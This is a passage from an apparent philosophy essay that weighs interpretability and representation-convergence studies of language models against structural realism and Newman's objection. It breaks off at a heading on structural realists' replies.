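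In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether a model's grasp of relations could help it connect words to something outside ordinary language. If a model has already learned how "north", "east" and "south" relate, it should need only a few examples to learn what all the direction words mean in an unfamiliar setting. They tested GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, and smaller models. Each prompt gave a few examples pairing words with states of a small grid world, and the model then had to label new cases.

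According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), GPT-3 could extend the examples to new grids and to related words that the examples left out, and its mistakes were intuitive. The smaller models could not do this. GPT-3 also succeeded when the researchers rotated the worlds, so that every direction word pointed somewhere unusual but the words still related to one another in the usual way. A model that had only memorised what "north" normally looks like on a grid would fail there, while one that knew the relations among directions could work out the remaining directions from a few cases.

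In the colour version, the examples came from one part of the colour space, such as shades of red, and the model had to name colours elsewhere in it. Yildirim and Paul report that the models did better than chance. This result is harder to interpret than the one with rotated grids, because GPT-3 may have seen some of the answers during training. Web pages often list colour names beside the numerical codes that screens use to display them.

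Patel and Pavlick concluded that a text-trained model may learn a conceptual structure rich enough that a small amount of further data could ground it. A structural realist could similarly say that the model already had the relations and learned from the examples which things stood in them. A few examples would not be enough for a model without the relations, and the smaller models' failure suggests that they lacked them.

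### Maps and dates

A probe is a simple predictor trained to read a property from a model's internal vectors. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used probes to look for a map of the world inside Llama 2, a family of text-trained models from Meta. They gave the models the names of 39,585 places, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, and recorded the internal vector at the last token of each name. The probe predicts a place's latitude as a weighted sum of the numbers in this vector, and its longitude as a second sum with different weights. Gurnee and Tegmark chose the weights that minimized error on some of the places, with a penalty for large weights, and then tested the probe on the others.

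For the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, the probe explained 91 per cent of the variation in the coordinates of the test places. It explained 86 per cent for places within the United States but only 36 per cent for places within New York City, many of which are obscure. Probes for time explained 84 per cent of the variation in when historical figures died and 89 per cent in when songs, films and books came out. Smaller models did worse on every set. A more flexible type of probe did hardly any better, which suggests that the model stores the information in a simple form. Asking for a place's latitude and longitude, rather than giving the model only the name, also made little difference.

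Earlier researchers had found traces of geography in text with cruder methods. As Gurnee and Tegmark note, Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan showed in 2009 that language encodes geographical information, and Louwerse and Nick Benesh later found the layout of Middle-earth in the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. The Middle-earth study shows that a good map inside a model isn't evidence that the place exists. The earlier studies of real geography covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations.

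High probe scores like those for Llama 2 do not establish what the model has learned. Suppose that its vectors recorded only which country each place was in. A probe could learn from its training examples that French places are at about 46 degrees north and Kenyan places are near the equator. It would then score well, although the countries' locations came from those examples and not from the model.

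Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by training the probe with one whole country left out at a time. They measured the error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to a place's true location than it put the place itself. For the largest model, the error was about 7 per cent when the probe had trained on other places in the same country, and 16 per cent when it had not. Random guessing would give 50 per cent. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right position relative to the others but in the wrong absolute position.

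This is what we would expect if the model had learned how places are arranged and the probe had supplied the human coordinate system and its scale. But Gurnee and Tegmark call the evidence weak. The model could instead have a hierarchy of regions that do not follow national borders. Labels such as "in Scandinavia" or "in West Africa" would then explain the result in the same way that country names did in the simpler explanation.

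A probe also cannot show that a model uses the information the probe finds. The vector for a city might indicate its longitude as a side effect of something else, as a person's accent indicates where they grew up. Gurnee and Tegmark addressed this by looking for individual neurons, the small units inside each layer, that respond to place or date, and they found several. In the smallest Llama 2 model, they fixed one date-sensitive neuron at different values while the model completed sentences about when a famous song, film and book appeared. The predicted decade changed for all three. This shows that the model used the neuron, at least for those sentences.

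### A pattern of relations separate from names

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) asked whether models also represent a pattern of relations separately from the things it relates. A map of real cities cannot show this, because it ties each relation to particular places. They tested 11 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each model read two short statements, such as "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol", then answered a question about a relationship they implied. The tests covered 14 such settings, including age comparisons and interactions between biological molecules, and each test had 50 trials with different names.

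Models with more than about ten billion parameters could answer most of the questions, for example by inferring that Carol is Alice's granddaughter. They did equally well when random three-letter strings replaced the names, which is some evidence that their answers do not depend on training text about people called Alice.

In the main experiments, Qin and colleagues altered the models' internal vectors. They recorded the vectors for the passage about Alice, Beth and Carol, and for a second passage in which Daisy has a daughter Eve and Eve has a daughter Fiona. They then replaced the vectors at the first mention of Beth with those from the first mention of Eve, and asked the model questions about the resulting mixture. If a model stores a relationship as a fact about a person, the vectors for Eve should include the information that her mother is Daisy, and the model should name Daisy as Eve's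 mother.

The model named Alice instead. It also treated Carol as Eve's daughter, although the second sentence still contained Beth's name. Eve had taken over Beth's whole position in the family. The best explanation is that the vectors contained both a name and a position in a pattern of relations. The middle position is the same in both families, so replacing the vectors changed only the name.

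The results count against a simpler explanation, that the model had just labelled the words as first, second, third and so on. If it had, Eve would only have replaced Beth in the first sentence, and nothing would have led the model to make Carol Eve's daughter. Qin and colleagues also changed the information about word order directly, and the answers hardly changed.

A further experiment showed how the name and the position combine. Write v(n, p) for the vector of name n in position p. The hypothesis is that this vector is approximately a sum,

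v(n, p) ≈ name(n) + position(p)

If so, the name drops out when we subtract the vector for Daisy as the grandmother from the vector for Daisy as the granddaughter:

v(Daisy, granddaughter) − v(Daisy, grandmother) ≈ position(granddaughter) − position(grandmother)

The same difference should therefore work for anyone. Qin and colleagues added it to the vector for Alice and subtracted it from the vector for Carol, and the model answered as if Alice and Carol had exchanged places. They found similar results in most of the settings and models they tested.

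Epistemic structural realism describes this better than the phrase "relations without relata", although this is the closest experimental counterpart to that phrase. Qin and colleagues draw the pattern as a triangle whose daughter is a square and a square whose daughter is a circle, where each shape could stand for anyone. A Ramsey sentence has the same form: something has a daughter who also has a daughter. So the pattern includes relata and leaves out only which individuals they are.

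The model's pattern may also contain more than the strictest structural realist would allow. The researchers combined passages from the same setting, which changed who stood in a relation. They didn't test whether the model represents a line of descent and an order of age as the same pattern, so its pattern might be specific to the relation of being a daughter. That would match a milder structural realism, on which we know which relation holds but not the individuals that stand in it.

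The relata in these experiments are also only names in a passage. The model can separate a family's structure from the name "Alice", but nobody tested whether it can separate that structure from a real woman, since the name referred to no one. Gemma 3 27B, the model the paper describes in most detail, accepts images, so it is not strictly a text-trained model. The pattern also appeared in the Llama and Qwen models, which take only text.

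Qin and colleagues also found that the models mostly did not keep a complete map of the family. In one test, they combined a model's vectors for the first half of a passage about a family in which Beth is Alice's daughter with its vectors for the second half of a passage about a family in which Beth is Alice's mother. Carol is Beth's daughter in both families. If the model had placed Carol on a single map as it read, her vectors from the second passage would have identified her as Alice's sister, but the models generally treated her as Alice's granddaughter. They seem to store each stated relationship separately and combine them when a question requires it, although some results for family trees did not fit this account.

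The links can even contradict each other. Qin and colleagues changed a small set of the stored values that the model retrieves when it answers, which made it identify Daisy as Beth's mother while still identifying Beth as Alice's daughter. People can also hold inconsistent beliefs, but in this model the two directions of one relationship turned out to rely on different stored information.

### Facts that models learn in one direction

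Qin and colleagues stated the relationships in the passage that the model was reading. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, studied relationships that a model must recall from training, and found that models were much less successful. Lukas Berglund and colleagues had already described part of this problem, which they called the reversal curse. A model that has learned "Tom's parent is Mary" often fails to identify Mary's child.

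Detkov and Thomson took existing language models with between 270 million and 4 billion adjustable numbers and trained them further on facts about 512 people. The relationships came from Wikidata, a public database, but the researchers changed the names so that the models could not already know the answers. They left out some facts that followed from the others and tested whether the models could supply them. There were three types:

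- An inverse: if B is A's successor, then A is B's predecessor.
- A composition: if B is A's parent and C is B's parent, then C is A's grandparent.
- A converse: if B is A's parent, then A is a child of B, who may have other children.

The result depended on how the training sentences were worded. Models trained on sentences that named everyone, such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", got about 1 per cent of the missing inverses and compositions right, hardly better than guessing. Other models were trained on sentences that left out the person in the middle, such as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", along with sentences that stated single facts. They got 45 per cent of the inverses and 73 per cent of the compositions right. Neither group learned the converses.

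The 73 per cent probably overstates how well the models combined separate facts. If a sentence gives Dana's parent's parent, a model only has to learn that this means the same as "grandparent". Detkov and Thomson tested how much this shortcut mattered by training small networks from scratch on an artificial world of 1,024 numbered states. When they removed the shortcut, accuracy fell from 92 to 50 per cent, so the networks could still combine separate facts, but less reliably.

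The artificial worlds also show why converses are hard to infer. When each parent had exactly one child, a network could infer the child from the parent 99 per cent of the time. A 10 per cent chance of a second child reduced this to 63 per cent, and a 50 per cent chance reduced it to 13 per cent. Parents in the Wikidata set had 2.5 children on average. The scoring did not penalise a model for naming another of the parent's children, so having several right answers does not fully explain the difficulty.

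Conclusions that needed several steps were harder still. In a world where two moves lead to the same place in either order, networks trained on pairs of moves got 95 per cent of the missing facts right when these followed directly from facts in the training set. Accuracy fell to 49 per cent for facts that took two steps because they depended on another missing fact, and to 15 per cent for facts that took three. Training on longer sequences of moves helped. With sequences of four, the networks got 95 per cent of the two-step facts right.

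These are small models by the standards of 2026, and the networks in the artificial worlds are tiny. Detkov and Thomson made some of the networks up to about 17 times larger and trained them on more states for longer, but those given every intermediate state still failed. This doesn't show how a leading system would perform. Relations are also easier to learn from ordinary text than from the training sentences, because writers often state well-known facts in both directions. One-way learning should therefore matter most for facts that appear rarely in the training text.

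### Whether a one-way learner knows the relation

Suppose a model answers "Ines" when asked for Dana's parent, but cannot name Dana when asked for Ines's child. On the mathematical definition of structure, "parent of" is a list of ordered pairs, and "child of" is the same list with every pair reversed. Anyone who has the whole list and can use it freely has both relations, so the model either lacks part of the list or cannot use it freely.

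The model may still have the information in some form. A printed phone book makes it easy to find a number from a name but very slow to find a name from a number, although it contains every pair. Similarly, we could find Ines's children by asking the model for the parent of each of the 512 people in turn. People have a milder version of this problem. Many can recite the alphabet but hesitate when asked which letter comes before Q. They still know the order, and can find the answer by reciting from an earlier letter until they reach Q. A model that writes out its reasoning could do something similar, but only if it first produced Dana's name, and nothing in the question about Ines prompts it to do so.

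Knowing what parenthood is differs from knowing who is whose parent. The experiments by Qin and colleagues suggest that large enough models have the first kind of knowledge. After reading that one stranger has another as a daughter, they can say who the mother is, whatever the names. A person who could not do this would not understand the word "daughter". The models that Detkov and Thomson trained lacked much of the second kind. They had stored many individual facts about a family but could not use them as a description of one family.

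This is a more serious fault for a structural realist than for someone who thinks of knowledge as a collection of facts. On the strictest version of the view, all we know about a relation is its formal properties, such as whether it can hold in both directions at once and what follows when two instances form a chain. If a model's stored facts do not combine in the way those properties require, the model lacks the structure that text was supposed to supply. It seems, then, that such a model knows that Dana's parent is Ines, and perhaps knows what parenthood is, but does not know the structure of the family.

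### Sensory and motor features

The colour experiments tested a sensory subject that people often write about. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with people much more broadly, across about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two large collections. The Glasgow Norms, with 829 participants, include judgements such as how pleasant or familiar a word is. The Lancaster Norms, with 3,500 participants, record how strongly people associate a word with each of the senses and with actions of different parts of the body. "Thunder", for example, should score high for hearing and low for the hands.

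The models were most like people on features that involve neither the senses nor movement, less like them on sensory features, and least like them on motor features. Models also trained on images were closer to people on features related to vision. This suggests that part of the gap came from the lack of images, though these models may differ from the text-only ones in other ways too.

Abdou and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found a similar pattern, in which models captured what kind of thing an object is, or what it is for, better than how it looks or feels. However, in their own preliminary test, two models trained on images or video as well as text matched colour space only about as well as the text-trained models did. Images may help with some visual features more than others, or those early models may have made poor use of them.

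The results of Xu and colleagues do not directly support the structural realist view that models learn the relations among concepts and miss the sensory qualities, because the ratings themselves capture relations. Someone who has never smelled anything could learn that smell matters more to people's idea of a rose than to their idea of a brick, and could put a hundred objects in the right order. That order is structure and can be stated in a sentence. So where a model's ratings differ from people's, it has missed some structure as well as whatever it could never have learned about the smell itself.

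Writers leave out what every reader already knows, which probably explains much of this gap, especially for movement. If so, more text of the same kind would improve a model's motor ratings only slowly, while text that describes ordinary movements in detail could improve them a good deal.

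## Agreement between models and continuity between theories

Although the training of one model has no counterpart to a change of theory, developers have trained many models separately. Researchers can ask what these models have in common, much as Worrall asked what successive theories of light have in common. He inferred that structure which survives a change of theory probably belongs to the world. The parallel argument for models is:

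1. As independently trained models become more capable, their internal vectors come to share relational structure.
2. The best explanation of this agreement is that the structure belongs to the world that the training data describes or depicts.
3. So capable models have probably captured some of the world's structure.

Agreement between models is in one respect better evidence than continuity between theories. Physicists often design a new theory to agree with the old one wherever the old one worked, so they create some of the continuity themselves. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Niels Bohr made such agreement a rule of method, the correspondence principle, which requires quantum mechanics to give the classical results in the limit of large systems. A model that starts training from random numbers has no access to the internal vectors of earlier models. However, developers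 copy one another's designs and train on much of the same text, so models can be alike for reasons that have little to do with the world.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The first premise comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", even when some learn from text and others from images. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things outside. Training data correspond to the shadows. The paper also relates its hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth.

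Like the researchers who studied colour words, they compare similarities with similarities. Suppose we have five photographs with captions. For each one, we find the nearest other photograph by a vision model's vectors and the nearest other caption by a language model's vectors:

| Item | Nearest photograph | Nearest caption | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | Zebra | Zebra | Yes |
| Zebra | Tiger | Horse | No |
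| Horse | Zebra | Zebra | Yes |
| Canoe | Yacht | Yacht | Yes |
| Yacht | Canoe | Canoe | Yes |

The models disagree only about the zebra, perhaps because stripes affect the vision model's vectors more. They score 4/5, or 0.8. Two unrelated models would score about 0.25, since each item has four possible neighbours.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and compared the ten nearest neighbours of each across models. Their score is the average share of those ten that two models have in common, which would be about 0.01 by chance. Better language models agreed more with vision models, and better vision models agreed more with language models. The highest scores were only about 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

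They also give a mathematical argument for an idealized case. Suppose a model learns to tell pairs of events that occur close together from pairs picked at random. With enough data, the similarity between its vectors for events a and b will equal, apart from a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

log [ P(a given b) / P(a) ]

If it rains in 10 per cent of all hours but in 80 per cent of hours with lightning, the ratio is 8 and its natural logarithm is about 2.1. Suppose every event has exactly one photograph and one sentence. Photographs of rain and lightning will then occur together as often as sentences about them do, so a model trained on either will learn the same similarities.

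Real photographs and sentences do not match one to one. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that words may fail to convey a total eclipse. They expect this mismatch to limit how closely text and image models can agree. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions improved the agreement.

### Which relations the models share

Some measures of similarity give high scores to models that have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes, the length of the vectors and the number of layers. If each vector contains several times as many numbers as there are items to compare, measures that use all the similarities at once will show some match even between random vectors. Layers matter because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer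 of the other and report the best score. Two models with 12 layers each allow 144 comparisons, while two with 40 layers allow 1,600, so the best score tends to be higher by luck alone. More capable models usually have longer vectors and more layers, so agreement could seem to rise with capability when only size had changed.

Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the captions many times, so they no longer match their photographs, and rerunning the whole analysis each time, including the search for the best layers. They then treat the score that only 5 per cent of the shuffles exceed as the new zero. If that threshold is 0.25, for example, a raw score of 0.40 becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.20.

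Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using the same number of captioned Wikipedia images as Huh and colleagues. Scores on centred kernel alignment, which compares the whole pattern of similarities, correlated with the language model's ability at 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. For the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or on the overall layout. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

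*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changed two things at once. The nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while centred kernel alignment is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. It finds each model's minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and calculates the fraction of links that two models share. The five items in the table need four links. Both models would link tiger to zebra, zebra to horse, and canoe to yacht. If one model linked the animals to the boats by joining horse to canoe, and the other by joining horse to yacht, they would share three of the four links and score 0.75.

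Across the 204 pairs, agreement on this measure survived the correction and generally rose with model size. You and colleagues then tested distances by giving each shared link the weight

exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

where d₁ and d₂ are the link's lengths in the two models, relative to the other distances in each. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. When τ is 0.1, a link that is 10 per cent longer in one model than in the other keeps about 39 per cent of its weight, and when τ is 0.01 it keeps almost none. At 0.1, local agreement fell to 39 per cent of its original score and global agreement to 35 per cent. At 0.01, they fell to 5.8 and 5.5 per cent. Some fall was inevitable, because any mismatch reduces the weight. The more important finding is that, as the test became stricter, agreement rose less and less with capability.

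The two papers agree that models share neighbours much more than distances, but disagree about whether the shared relations are only local. You et al. make the cleaner comparison because they vary scale and distance separately. However, their global measure overlaps with the local one. It uses a minimum spanning tree, which links each item to its nearest neighbour, so more than half of the tree's links connect nearest neighbours. This partly explains why the two measures had a correlation of 0.97 across the model pairs, and it weakens the evidence that models agree on the overall layout.

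Two models that agree on relations but not on distances still share some structure, though less than if they agreed on both. Two maps might show the same towns as neighbours but stretch different regions by different amounts. A structural realist could accept this weaker agreement, but would also want to know how detailed the shared relations are.

With only 1,024 images, a photograph of a car may have a bus as its nearest neighbour because the set contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) increased the number of possible neighbours to 15 million, and the score for one language model and one vision model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a large enough set, the vision model might pick out a car in the same pose, and the language model might pick out a caption about the same type of car. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored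 between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets.

Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between text and images remained stable when they counted the nearest 1 per cent of items instead of the nearest ten. Ten items out of 1,024 is also about 1 per cent, so they interpret the "local" agreement that Gröger and colleagues found as agreement about broad categories. Longer, more detailed captions helped, but the benefit levelled off at between 100 and 250 words. Agreement between text and image models, measured by representational similarity analysis, was still only 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between two vision models.

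They also found that, among newer language models, those with better scores on reasoning tests no longer agreed more closely with a vision model. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that agreement keeps rising for newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough. It also reports that text and image models agree much less with each other than models of the same kind do. The first premise is therefore true only in a weak form, in which text and image models share broad categories and some of the relations among them.

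### Whether the world explains the agreement

Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, remarks that if neural networks discover real patterns, we should expect networks of different designs to converge. The mathematical argument from Huh and colleagues has the same form, as does a theorem in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) about a family of training methods that researchers use in practice. According to the theorem, if two kinds of data render the same world, and each training pair shows the same state of that world, the two models' solutions will be the same up to a rotation. These arguments all infer agreement from a shared world. The second premise relies on the reverse inference, so its defenders also have to rule out other causes of agreement.

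The most obvious explanation for agreement between language models is shared text, since models from different companies learn from many of the same web pages. If two newspapers reprint one agency's report, their agreement is no evidence that the report is true. Similarly, language models could all repeat the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from space because they learned it from the same pages.

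Shared design may also explain agreement between models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random, untrained weights were more alike on centred kernel alignment (0.864) than trained models (0.612). A high score can therefore arise without any learning. The two figures are a poor guide to how much trained models have in common, however, because Gröger and colleagues showed that the length of the vectors can inflate this measure.

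Huh and colleagues themselves suggest that models converge partly because large networks favour simple solutions. This preference would make networks alike because of how they learn, whatever the world was like. They add that the laws of nature may be simple too, so the simplest solution might be close to the truth, but the simplicity of those laws is a further assumption.

Agreement between text and image models is better evidence than agreement among text models, because the two kinds of model can learn from entirely different data. Some vision models learn from captions or category labels, but DINOv2, the vision model in Koepke and colleagues' main tests, learns from images alone. Shared text therefore cannot explain why its vectors and a language model's vectors both put tigers nearer to zebras than to yachts. However, the score for this pair of models fell to 0.008 when there were 15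 million items to choose from, which weakens the case for the second premise. So the best evidence that the world explains the agreement concerns coarse structure.

Human choices may also explain some of that. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that models of text, images and sound share a structure with each other and with recordings of brain activity. But they reject the conclusion that this structure is a fundamental level of reality. It might come from the methods that turn data into vectors, from the way human brains process information, or from the environments people live in. People photograph the things that interest them and write about the same things. The colours in a photograph also reflect human biology, since camera makers chose red, green and blue to suit the human eye. This matters for one of Huh and colleagues' examples, in which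 they recovered roughly the human arrangement of colours from how often colours occur together in images, and a similar arrangement from text.

*Reality and Practice* draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy to give the hypothesis a relational reading. It accepts that models are converging, but points out that the mathematics used by Huh and colleagues is purely relational. They compare models only through similarities between items, and their idealized argument ends in a statistic about which items occur together in the data. Neither the comparison nor the argument requires a Platonic reality behind the data. On the relational reading, models converge on a system of human use that links words and images through practice, within physical limits. The pattern would change as the practice changed. For example, people once used "telephone" mostly with words such as "operator" and "exchange",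 and now often use it with "app".

Epistemic structural realists can accept the point about the mathematics, since they also claim to know only relations. They disagree with proponents of the relational reading about whether those relations hold in the world or in human practice. Landau and Keren (2026) make a related distinction in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. On a modest reading of the hypothesis, models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data. On a stronger reading, they recover the structure of reality. Landau and Keren argue that agreement between models does not by itself establish the stronger reading, which also needs an account of what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another.

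Culcu built a decision tree, drawing on Worrall and other structuralists, to find out which position researchers take when they write about neural networks. The tree sorts papers partly by whether their authors treat the structure in a network as discovered or imposed. Three of the five papers it was applied to fell under structural idealism, the view that people impose structures on experience to organise it and make predictions, and none fell under structural realism. This is very little evidence about the field, since one person classified all five papers, and Huh and colleagues' paper, an obvious candidate for realism, was not among them. But structural idealism is a useful name for the view that the shared structure comes from the designs and data that people choose, which is the main alternative to the second premise.

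### Structure that does not survive

Worrall's argument depends on structure surviving when theories change, and critics object that sometimes it does not. In Newton's physics, all events have a single order in time, so if two events are not simultaneous, the same one came first for every observer. In Einstein's special relativity, two observers in relative motion can disagree about which of two distant events came first without either being mistaken. This is a loss of structure in the exact sense, because "earlier than" no longer puts all events in one order.

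A structural realist can reply that Newton's order of events survives as a good approximation at everyday speeds and distances, or that his successful predictions never depended on the exact order of distant events. Either reply may be correct, but the realist also needs a way to tell, before the next theory arrives, which parts of a current theory's structure will survive. Otherwise, the claim that structure survives only describes whatever happened to last.

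Models can lose shared structure too. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP, a vision model trained with captions, agreed with language models more than other vision models did, but agreed less after further training to classify images. Koepke and colleagues found that many shared neighbours disappeared as they added more items, because the new items included closer neighbours, which usually differed between the models. The second case is more like a change of theory, since a relation that seemed common to both models turned out to depend on the small amount of data the researchers had used.

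The objection is easier to answer for models in one way, because researchers can measure the loss and predict what is most at risk, namely distances and fine distinctions within a category. But much less survives than in optics, since a match between neighbours doesn't yield exact quantities as Fresnel's equation does.

### Ladyman's charge about theory change

James Ladyman argues that even if structure always survives changes of theory, epistemic structural realism copes with those changes hardly any better than ordinary realism does. Suppose we replace Fresnel's theory with its Ramsey sentence, "There is something that fills all of space, is elastic, and vibrates according to these equations." As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, this sentence still implies that the thing exists, and it refers to whatever the original theory referred to. If nothing fits the description, the Ramsey sentence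 is false, just as the theory was. If the electromagnetic field fits it well enough, then Fresnel was referring to the field, as some ordinary realists already held. Leaving out "is elastic" would help, but before Maxwell nobody had a good reason to leave out that part rather than another. Ladyman takes this as a reason to prefer ontic structural realism.

This charge is weaker against the argument from convergence. Comparing internal vectors involves no claim about what tigers are, so a later model cannot overturn such a claim while keeping the relations. Defenders of the argument therefore do not have to explain away anything like the ether.

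For the same reason, though, the argument from convergence lacks much of what made Worrall's case persuasive. Fresnel's equations are impressive because they survived a change in what physicists believed light to be. Most language models learn from texts whose authors largely agree about what exists, so the agreement between these models has not survived any such change. A closer parallel would be to compare the vectors for words about light in two models, one trained only on texts from before 1860 and the other only on texts from after 1905. If the relations between the vectors matched even though the texts gave different accounts of light, the models would show structure surviving a change of theory. Even then, the continuity might come from the physicists who wrote the later texts.

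Ladyman's view suggests a stricter test. He holds that what survives a change of theory is modal structure, which includes facts about what would happen if conditions were different. Newton explained why the same side of the Moon always faces the Earth. Physicists still accept his explanation, and what it implies about how the Moon would behave in other circumstances, although general relativity has replaced his theory of gravity. Similarity scores do not measure modal structure. Two models could have the same neighbours for "Moon" and still give different answers about what would happen if the Moon were twice as far away. *Convergence Without Understanding* gives some reason to expect such differences. The agreement it reports between language models was concentrated in the layers before they settled on an answer, and was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

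## Newman's objection and the reply from inherited reference

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman argued, against Russell, that a purely structural claim about a collection of things gives no information except how many things there are. His argument applies to anyone who claims to know structure alone. If Newman was right, a model could learn exactly the right structure from text, agree about it with every other model, and still have learned almost nothing about the world.

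### Ramsey sentences

Philosophers now usually discuss the objection in terms of Ramsey sentences, which the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey introduced in 1929 and which put "there is something that..." in place of each theoretical term. Suppose the doctors in a town explain an outbreak of rashes with a theory of two lines:

1. A person has the rash if and only if that person carries the virus.
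2. Anyone who touches a carrier becomes a carrier.

Write R(x) for "x has the rash", T(x, y) for "x touches y" and V(x) for "x carries the virus". If we ignore the delay between contact and infection, the theory is

∀x (R(x) ↔ V(x)) and ∀x ∀y (if T(x, y) and V(y), then V(x))

where ∀x means "for every person x" and ↔ means "if and only if". The doctors can see who has the rash and who touches whom, but they can't see the virus. We therefore put a variable P in place of V and add ∃P, which means "there is some property P such that":

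∃P [ ∀x (R(x) ↔ P(x)) and ∀x ∀y (if T(x, y) and P(y), then P(x)) ]

In English, the sentence reads, "There is some property that people have exactly when they have the rash, and anyone who touches a person with this property acquires it too." The words "rash" and "touch" keep their ordinary meanings, but "virus" no longer appears.

Grover Maxwell used Ramsey sentences to explain how scientists can talk about things they have never encountered. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that we understand some words through acquaintance, or direct awareness of what they stand for, but understand others, such as "virus", only by description, as whatever plays the right part in the theory. Maxwell thought that we know unobservable things only by description.

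### How structure reduces to number

Newman's argument has five steps:

1. Suppose all we know about some collection is that a relation with a certain structure, W, holds among its members.
2. On the mathematical definition, a relation between pairs of things is just a list of ordered pairs.
3. According to set theory, every possible list of pairs from the collection exists, whether or not anyone has a use for it.
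4. We can therefore take any other collection of the same size that has structure W, match its members one to one with ours, and copy its list of pairs across.
5. The copied list is a relation over our collection, and it has structure W. So our original claim was bound to be true of any collection of the right size.

A teapot, the Moon and Napoleon have no obvious order, but the list of pairs (teapot, Moon), (teapot, Napoleon) and (Moon, Napoleon) is a relation that puts the teapot first, the Moon second and Napoleon third. This relation has the same structure as "cheaper than" among the cookbook, the novel and the atlas. The three things can be ordered in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, and each order gives a relation with that structure. There are 2⁹ = 512 relations over three things in total, because each of the nine ordered pairs, including each thing paired with itself, can be on the list or off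 it.

If someone tells us that some relation puts three hidden things in order, we learn only that there are three of them. We would learn more if they said that the first is lighter than the second. But then we would know which relation it was, and the strictest structural realists deny that we know which relations hold between unobservable things.

Russell accepted the objection in a letter to Newman the same year. He wrote that his claim to know only the structure of the physical world was either false or trivial, and that he was ashamed not to have noticed this himself. He added that he had not really meant it, because he had always assumed that physical events are continuous in space and time with our percepts. This assumption avoids the objection by giving up the strictest version of the view. It also fits Elkind and Shipley's reading of Russell, according to which we know from experience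 what a few physical relations are.

In 1985 the philosophers William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman applied the objection to theories that keep their observational terms. They pointed out that if a theory is consistent and all its observational consequences are true, its Ramsey sentence must also be true, provided the world contains the right number of things. In the theory of the rash, suppose that anyone who touches a person with the rash gets the rash. Then the property of having the rash fits the Ramsey sentence. The sentence would be true even if there were no virus and a chemical on people's skin caused the rash. A rival theory with "is under a curse" in place of "carries the virus" would have the same Ramsey sentence.

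Demopoulos and Friedman concluded that, on Russell's view, "only cardinality questions are open to discovery", meaning questions about how many things a collection contains. Apart from what we can observe, we would know everything else in advance. This is a problem for structural realists, who wanted to believe more about the unobservable world than strict empiricists do.

### Ajax, Betty and Chad

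The objection seems to apply with more force to text-trained models. The doctors understood "rash" and "touch" independently of their theory, but a text-trained model has never encountered a rash, so "rash" seems to be one more placeholder. If every word is a placeholder, then the model has learned only that some things stand in some relations, which would be true of any large enough collection of things.

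Jochen Szangolies, in an essay that applies Newman's objection to language models, uses an example about three people called Ajax, Betty and Chad, which he adapts from the philosopher Tim Button. The example depends on a permutation, a reshuffling of which name goes with which person. To see how this works, suppose that Ajax admires Betty, Betty admires Chad, and nobody else admires anyone. Here are two ways to interpret sentences about them:

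| | Usual interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Ajax" stands for | Ajax | Betty |
| "Betty" stands for | Betty | Chad |
| "Chad" stands for | Chad | Ajax |
| "Admires" holds for | (Ajax, Betty), (Betty, Chad) | (Betty, Chad), (Chad, Ajax) |

"Ajax admires Betty" is true on both interpretations. On the second, it means that Betty stands in the new relation to Chad, and that pair is on the new list. "Chad admires Ajax" is false on both, since the second interpretation would require the pair (Ajax, Betty), which is not on the new list. Every other sentence made from these names and this verb also has the same truth value on both. We could extend this method to a whole library if we reinterpreted every other word in the same way. A model would receive identical tokens under either interpretation, so nothing in the text could be evidence for one over the other.

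A text-trained model has more than placeholders, though, because it encounters tokens, and its predictions about the next token can be wrong, much as the doctors' predictions about rashes can. Facts about tokens therefore serve as observations. Demopoulos and Friedman's result then implies that if a model knows only the structure of the described world, this knowledge adds only the number of things in that world to what the model knows about text. Many sceptics about language models already believe something similar, that models know only which words go together.

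### Replies from structural realists

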